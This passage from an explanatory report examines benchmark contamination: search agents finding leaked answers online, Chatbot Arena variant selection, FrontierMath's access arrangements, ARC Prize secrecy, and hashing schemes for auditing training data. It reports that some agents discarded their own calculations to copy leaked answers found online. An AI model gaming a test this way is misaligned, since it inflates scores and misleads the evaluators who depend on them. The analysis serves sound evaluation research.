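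The agents did so for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2–4% in GPQA. In some logs, an agent discarded its own calculation and gave the answer it had found. To check whether those questions were easier than the rest, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point, which matters mainly for ranking models with close scores.

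The 3% is a minimum, because the check recognised only copies on one site with the benchmark's name in the address. Limiting the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Later pages elsewhere may have leaked answers too, although losing useful new pages unrelated to the test could also explain the lower scores. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the rate depends heavily on the search tool.

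Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but people have downloaded the questions and posted open copies, some with the canary string removed.

A follow-up, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), looked at medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested leak detectors on reasoning models) ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six benchmarks. They distinguished between pages that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. A language model judged whether a page revealed the answer, and on one benchmark it found 83% of the cases that human annotators had identified, with no false alarms.

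The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows the score after removing every question whose answer the agent had seen online.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share with answer seen online | Score | Score without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
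| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical subset) | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to come from comparing the full score with the score on questions where the agent retrieved no suspicious address. Most of the suspicious addresses did not lead to an answer, and the agent saw the answer to only three of the 149 questions. Counting only those three questions, inflation is about 1.5 points.

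Removing questions is also an imperfect correction, because an agent probably searches longer when a question is hard and so finds more copies of hard questions. This may explain why the agent scored only 62% on the MedMCQA questions where it found the question but not the answer. Finding the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it retrieved the leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later, counting steps with no answer as wrong.

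A high leak rate does not always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks could not have added much.

Developers have found similar leaks in their own results. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that a model can answer only by searching the web, so evaluators cannot block web access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check of the best single-agent run found three answers that the model had reached by unintended means and that the first check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. With several cooperating agents, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the system still answered eight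 correctly. Marking every flagged answer wrong can therefore make the score too low, while counting them all as correct makes it too high.

Coding benchmarks can leak answers even without web access. A software project usually keeps a record of every change, which includes the fix for any bug that someone has already repaired. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it therefore deletes all project history after the date of the bug report, in addition to disconnecting the test environment from the network.

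### Why separate data sets do not prevent this

EASA's clauses compare the training, validation and test sets, but a model that can look things up can also use whatever it retrieves while answering. Even if a developer proved that the three sets share nothing, the model could still copy an answer from a forum. It could also copy the answer to a question written after the training cutoff, once the solution is online.

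When a model can search the web during a test, the system under test is the model together with the web. Hoeffding's inequality requires this system to be independent of the test items, but the web contains them. The runway detector avoids this problem because its only input is camera pictures. It would have the same problem if the aircraft carried a database of the test pictures with the runways already marked.

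For many uses, the model should be allowed to look things up during the test. A model at a maintenance desk should consult the manuals, and a test without them would not measure how well it does that job. The test has to exclude the answer key, which does not exist for real users' questions. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of pages. Before the test, an applicant could search that collection for test questions with the methods used on a training corpus, and put it under configuration management so that an assessor could repeat the run. This would make the test less realistic, because the web that the model uses in service will keep changing. If the test has to use the live web, the applicant needs to log every page the model opens, and commercial agents often do not provide such a log.

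### Choosing among private variants

A test can lose its independence even when nobody has seen the questions in advance. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into a rating for each model. Visitors keep writing new requests, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies were able to test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to publish. They counted 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data the site collected, which could help a company train its models to suit the site's visitors.

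The site's operators replied that they publish a rating only for the version a company releases, so a company cannot simply report the best result from its private tests. They objected to the paper's simulation, which they said treated the variants as equally good. If one variant is better, finding it is the purpose of testing. They also disputed several of the paper's counts.

As an illustration, if the 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the luckiest variant would appear about 20 points better than it is. If the published rating uses only votes cast after the company made its choice, this advantage disappears. If it also includes the earlier votes, and they make up a tenth of the total, about two points remain. The operators' first argument therefore holds only to the extent that fresh votes outnumber the votes that guided the choice. Their second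 holds when variants differ a lot, but companies often compare versions that differ only slightly, and luck then determines much of the ranking.

A company that has tried 27 versions has also learned what Arena voters like, perhaps longer or friendlier answers, and fresh votes do not remove this effect. The chosen version may be better at pleasing those voters. In that case, its rating is accurate for them but a poor guide to anyone else's needs. The rebuilt image test sets offer some reassurance about reuse, but the teams in that case did not also receive data from the test to train on.

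Testing the 27 variants falls under EASA's warning about iteration, though it would not breach the rule against common data points. An assessor would need to know how many versions the company tested and which votes counted towards the published rating, but public rankings usually omit both.

### How far the published cases generalise

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can occur and how it happens. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from an identifier, which shows that the problem was not new to the model. A case can also correct a plausible assumption, such as the idea that restricting access to a benchmark keeps its answers off the web.

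Case reports cannot show how common leaks are. OpenAI's report does not give the share of SWE-bench problems that each model had seen. A leak rate measured on one system may also not apply to another. Wang and colleagues found leak rates of 60%, 9% and 0% for three agents on the same 100 MedQA questions. The agent with the 0% rate appeared to search medical sources instead of the general web, and its leak rate was 78% on a benchmark built from medical abstracts.

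A leak is also documented only if someone looks for it, finds it and decides to publish it. Searches that find nothing are rarely published, which makes leaks seem more common than they are. But some leaks go unreported because developers have little reason to publicise those that inflate their own scores, and outsiders often lack the logs to find them. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The published cases probably over-represent leaks that are easy to recognise, such as fixes reproduced word for word, compared with paraphrases or practice on similar problems.

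OpenAI has an interest in the findings because it competes with two of the companies whose models it examined, but it also published evidence against its own model, which makes the report more credible. Anthropic warns in its system card that contamination may have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on AIME 2025. The model's training data included public web pages collected up to May 2025, about three months after the contest. The system card gives no estimate of the inflation, so readers cannot correct the score.

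## Secret test sets and records of where data came from

An assessor can also ask for records of who held the test questions, who could read them and when, and where the training data came from. With these records, the assessor doesn't have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. The records are only as reliable as the people who keep them, but aviation authorities already depend on such evidence because they can't watch every engineer at work.

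### Who holds the questions

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which the test-taker must work out an unfamiliar rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version has two secret sets, one private and one semi-private, with 120 tasks each.

ARC Prize decides its contests using the private set, which almost nobody can read. Entrants submit programs, which run on the tasks without internet access so the tasks stay on the machine. During the 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed entrants their scores on the semi-private set and kept the private set for the final ranking. Entrants also had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. They could tune their programs to the semi-private scores, as developers do with a validation set, but could not use the private scores to choose between versions.

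This arrangement excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their developers' servers. To test those, ARC Prize sends them a separate set of tasks over the internet. It calls these tasks semi-private because it accepts that some may leak this way over time. Its main protection is a zero data retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the tasks. ARC Prize leaves web search off, since a search query could put a task on the web. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

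ARC Prize has no obvious way to check that a developer has deleted the tasks, so it relies on the developer's promise to do so, but it does insist on that promise. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that all users let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that condition.

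A developer that funds a test may also get access to it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and can read most of it. The table compares the arrangements, using FrontierMath counts from before a revision in June 2026.

| Arrangement | What the developer gets | Example | What an assessor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders run the program offline | Nothing | ARC Prize's private set | The few people with access |
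| Outsiders send the questions to the developer's servers | The questions, at each run | ARC Prize's semi-private set | The developer's promise to delete them |
| The developer has the questions, outsiders keep the solutions | The questions, permanently | 53 FrontierMath problems | That the developer did not solve them and train on the result |
| The developer has both | Everything | 265 FrontierMath problems | The developer's promise not to train on them |

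### How each use wears out a secret set

Running a test on the developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer, and the score reveals some information about the answers. For a fresh set of 120 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 12 points. If a developer receives ten exact scores and uses each one to decide what to change next, counting the possible histories as described earlier gives a worst-case margin of 46 points. Real developers are unlikely to get near that worst case from total scores alone. ARC Prize still tells developers not to use its tests for repeated tuning, and it cites limiting exposure as one reason it doesn't test every model.

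Marking individual questions reveals much more. A developer that runs the model has its answers on file, so if the outsider reports that the answer to question 17 is right, the developer has the solution, even though nobody sent it.

ARC Prize checks whether its semi-private tasks have leaked by comparing scores on them with scores on its public tasks, which anyone can train on. If the gap narrows over time, it treats this as a possible sign of a leak. However, the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly everything in both sets. The method also works only if scores are higher on the public tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, ARC Prize expects the semi-private scores to be higher, so a leak there would widen the gap.

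ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to check outside submissions. For ARC-AGI-2 it accepts a new score only if the two are within 3 points of each other. A program that solves half the tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points on 120 tasks, so it would fail this check by chance about half the time even without a leak. For ARC-AGI-3 the limit is 15 points, which could let a sizeable leak through.

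### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. In December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed it solved 25% of the problems. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding but did not say which parts of the benchmark OpenAI could read.

More details became public in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had their statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, which Epoch AI requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an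 AI company was paying for them, but many did not know, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have told them. Meyer (2025) reported on the reaction in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

The same agreement lets Epoch AI test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. Epoch AI may not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors could not study them as OpenAI could.

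In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An assessor cannot inspect a verbal agreement to find out exactly what it covers. The agreement Besiroglu described would not obviously stop OpenAI from using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch AI's staff also differed on whether the held-out problems existed yet. Besiroglu wrote as though they did, but Elliot Glazer, the organisation's lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still developing them. He believed OpenAI's o3 score was accurate, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

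In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to the plan itself because OpenAI would own and read the statements of the held-out problems too. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The experiments with planted test questions partly address his objection, since questions without answers usually did little to raise scores. But a company that has a problem statement can pay a mathematician to solve it, or have a strong model attempt it a thousand times, and then train on the result. Withholding the solution makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

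Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. A leak could cause such a drop, but so could more ordinary differences between the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a stronger program around the model, more computing power and a different subset of problems as possible reasons for OpenAI's higher score. OpenAI also described the released o3 as tuned for speed. Whatever the cause, an assessor who had only OpenAI's figure would have considerably overestimated the released model.

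### What the held-out problems show

OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems, but Epoch AI gave it less access to them. Two of the problems are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the other 48, while Epoch AI keeps those for the remaining 20 private. In the older Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 non-public statements and 237 of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

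Publishing these counts lets anyone compare a model's scores on the two groups, as the table does for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5.2 figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Some of the counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
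| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 32 points higher on the held-out problems than on the problems OpenAI can read. Epoch AI reads this as showing no evidence of overfitting, and the gap is indeed not such evidence, because training on the solutions would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI can read. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least this unlikely only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier for models, perhaps because of the subjects they cover. That difference in difficulty could hide a leak. If a clean model would have solved 5% of the problems OpenAI can read and 50% of the held-out ones, a leak that raised the 5% to 18% would produce exactly GPT-5.2 Pro's scores.

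This is the difference in difficulty, D, from the comparison of old and new questions. A model from a company without access, such as Google's Gemini, would be a natural control. If Gemini also did much better on the 20 held-out problems, the gap would come from the problems. Choosing the held-out problems at random would have avoided most of this issue.

On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, a gap has to reach about 15 points to be significant. The result is compatible with no leak, and also with a leak that raised the score on the 237 problems by 10 points or more.

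The held-out Tier 4 problems are not completely secret. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the problem statements went to OpenAI's servers. Neither of Epoch AI's posts on those runs gives data retention terms.

Keeping a problem secret also does not ensure that it is new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that shortened much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too.

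Epoch AI revised the whole benchmark in June 2026. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Secrecy probably delayed the corrections, because few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could read the problems and report errors. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4. The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, including the two public ones. If the score covers the other 41, the model got one wrong. The revision removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain, and the model must have solved at least 12 of them. Assuming that the revision did not widen OpenAI's access, training on the solutions OpenAI had been given can't explain those 12. This is better evidence than any of the earlier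 comparisons, because the model solved nearly every problem, so a difference in difficulty between the two groups can't explain the result. However, the score is OpenAI's own figure, and earlier runs had already exposed the held-out problem statements.

Epoch AI's newer collection of unsolved problems has no answer key that could leak. Instead, a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI offers access to the verifiers for a fee, to anyone on the same non-exclusive terms, according to its *FrontierMath* page on the open problems. A developer who buys access could use a verifier to reward a model during reinforcement learning. This matters less for an unsolved problem, because a correct solution is useful however the model found it.

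### Keeping the builders away from the test

Rules about who may see a test set are standard in safety engineering. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. The method covers cars, medical devices and other machines, and it requires three separate data sets:

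- Development data, on which the team trains and tunes the model.
- Internal test data, which the same team uses to decide whether the model is ready.
- Verification data, which the developers never see.

Developers who know the verification data tend to fix the particular failures it reveals. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a team can always find a model that handles one known picture correctly but is no better at the general case the picture represents. They therefore require a verification log that records, among other things, how the verifiers kept the data away from the developers. In the safety case, this log is the evidence that verification was independent.

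Hawkins and colleagues combine two kinds of independence that EASA keeps apart, that of the data and that of the verifiers, by hiding the verification data from the people who build the model. They require more separation when the risk is higher. For a medical system, the verification data might come from different hospitals, and in more critical cases the verifiers might belong to a different team or organisation.

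An aviation applicant would have to adapt two parts of this. Hawkins and colleagues want verifiers to look for conditions that might break the model, such as fog, rain and ice together. Test data chosen this way is good for finding failures, but estimating the failure rate in service requires a representative sample. They also expect teams to go back to earlier stages when verification fails. The developers then learn something about the verification data, so the log would have to record what the verifiers told the developers.

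A log of this kind would have settled much of the argument about FrontierMath. Unlike the verbal agreement, it would have recorded which OpenAI employees could open the problem files, on which dates, and whether any of them worked on training.

Developers and outside evaluators now divide the work of testing in several ways. Epoch AI itself ran the tests of GPT-5.4 before the model's release. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on the problems 16 times, under conditions it controlled, and Epoch AI graded the answers. ARC Prize also tests unreleased models. It publishes the results within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors cannot delay them.

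Government institutes mostly test models by looking for weaknesses. This doesn't require a secret answer key, so their work provides little evidence about whether benchmark scores are sound. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get around the safeguards of Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. In the EU, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts for the European Commission, commits companies with the most capable models to bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

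Outside evaluators also need to know which model they are testing. When Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. The company Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of its tasks. In Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read just the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Aviation's configuration management exists partly to prevent such mix-ups.

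Keeping a test's solutions secret doesn't control how a developer produces its answers. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. They encrypted the solutions and released them on 13 February. OpenAI published its attempts the next day. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but OpenAI's models had worked alongside human experts. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the method left a lot to be desired. The human help made the result hard to interpret, even without a leak of the solutions.

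### Tracing text from the web

To meet EASA's traceability clause for a web corpus, a developer would need a copy of each page as it was on the day of collection, the program that extracted its text, and the rules that removed duplicates and poor-quality pages. The web address alone is not enough, because pages change and disappear.

Open corpora come closest, because an outsider with enough storage can repeat much of the processing. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a passage from a model's answer and finds documents in the training data that contain the same words. If a model answered our density-altitude question with a sentence from a flying school's website, the tool could find the page. It would not show that the page caused the answer, and it would miss a paraphrase. If the flying school had copied the question from an exam paper, nothing in the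 corpus would record that either.

Most developers of frontier models disclose far less. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private data sets, and synthetic data from other models. It says it removed duplicates and filtered the data, and it names its web crawler. An assessor could not use this description to trace any document or estimate how much of the data came from each kind of source.

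The EU's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content, using a European Commission template. The company names the large public data sets it used, says whether it licensed private data or used synthetic data, and lists the web domains from which it collected the most text, generally the top 10% by amount of content. The summary covers both pretraining and post-training.

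Suppose the pilot's exam question leaked through a forum thread. If the forum is large, the summary may list its domain, and an assessor would then know that the company had collected text from the forum, but not whether that text included the thread. If the forum is small, the summary probably won't list it. The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, and it is more useful to a publisher checking whether a company used its website than to someone looking for one question.

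The template does require one item that helps with contamination, the latest date on which the company collected training data. An assessor needs this date to rely on a contest held after training.

The Code of Practice covers contamination in its requirements for rigorous evaluation. Its examples of good practice include keeping test data out of training by separating the two and respecting canary strings. The aim is similar to that of EASA's clause on common data points, but the Code sets no level of independence in advance and no matching rule.

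### Fixing the training data before the test exists

A developer who doesn't want to publish its training data can still commit to them. The tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The scheme would work as follows:

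1. The developer makes a manifest, a list of every document in the training data with its hash, source and date of collection.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left, called the root.
3. It publishes the root, which is only 64 characters long, somewhere that records the date and cannot be altered later.
4. Outsiders write the test.
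5. The developer lets an auditor into its premises. The auditor recalculates the root from the stored data and compares it with the published one.
6. If they match, the auditor searches the data for anything too similar to the test questions, using a matching rule fixed beforehand.

The hashing takes little compute. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 88 terabytes, and one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need about a day. The pairing in step 2 also lets the developer prove that a single document was on the list without showing the others. For ten billion documents, the proof is 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

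The auditor needs the full text of every document to do the search in step 6. A random sample would probably miss the test questions. If 1,000 documents out of ten billion contain them, a sample of a million documents would include 0.1 of those on average. The auditor can't search the hashes either, because the hash of a document that contains a question is unrelated to the hash of the question itself.

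Because the test is newer than the root, its questions can be in the committed data only if somebody had already written them. The search in step 6 therefore looks for older versions, like the Quora post that resembled an AIME problem. It can also partly check the second half of EASA's definition, for example by counting how many documents come from the same examiner or exam board.

A developer who only wants to show that no test question entered training can do so more easily by publishing a hash of the finished model's parameters before anyone writes the test. Those parameters can't depend on questions that didn't exist yet, whatever data went into training. An auditor would still have to check that the model under test has that hash, which for a commercial service means going to the developer's servers. This is probably the more practical scheme for a company that wants to sell a fixed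 model to an aviation applicant. Unlike the manifest, it wouldn't let an auditor find older versions of questions.

A developer could commit to a clean manifest and then train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem with a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. The developer hands over the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals.

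A model's loss on a batch of documents is unusually low right after it processes them, then rises as the model forgets. The verifier can therefore check whether a saved copy shows a dip in loss on the documents that the developer lists for the preceding stretch of training. If the dip is missing, the developer probably did not train on those documents at that point. The verifier can also repeat a stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. Choi and colleagues add a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it cannot pick them to suit a forged record.

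In Choi and colleagues' experiments on language models, these checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on earlier schemes. But they acknowledge that the method does not catch small additions of data, and a leaked benchmark is very small. A thousand questions of 100 tokens each make 100,000 tokens. If a verifier divides a run of 15 trillion tokens into 100 stretches, the benchmark makes up less than a millionth of one stretch. Repeated training also gives slightly different results on real hardware, so the verifier has to tolerate differences, and the effect of a few copies of a question would be too small to distinguish from them. The experiments with planted questions suggest that a few copies can still raise a score.

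The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training text. A manifest could list the tasks and the programs that check the answers, but the text does not exist yet when the developer publishes the root. The verifier also needs the training data, the code and the model, which companies guard closely.

An auditor should also insist on one root for each training run, published before the run starts. Otherwise a developer could publish roots for several versions of its data, wait until the test appears, and show the auditor whichever version is cleanest.
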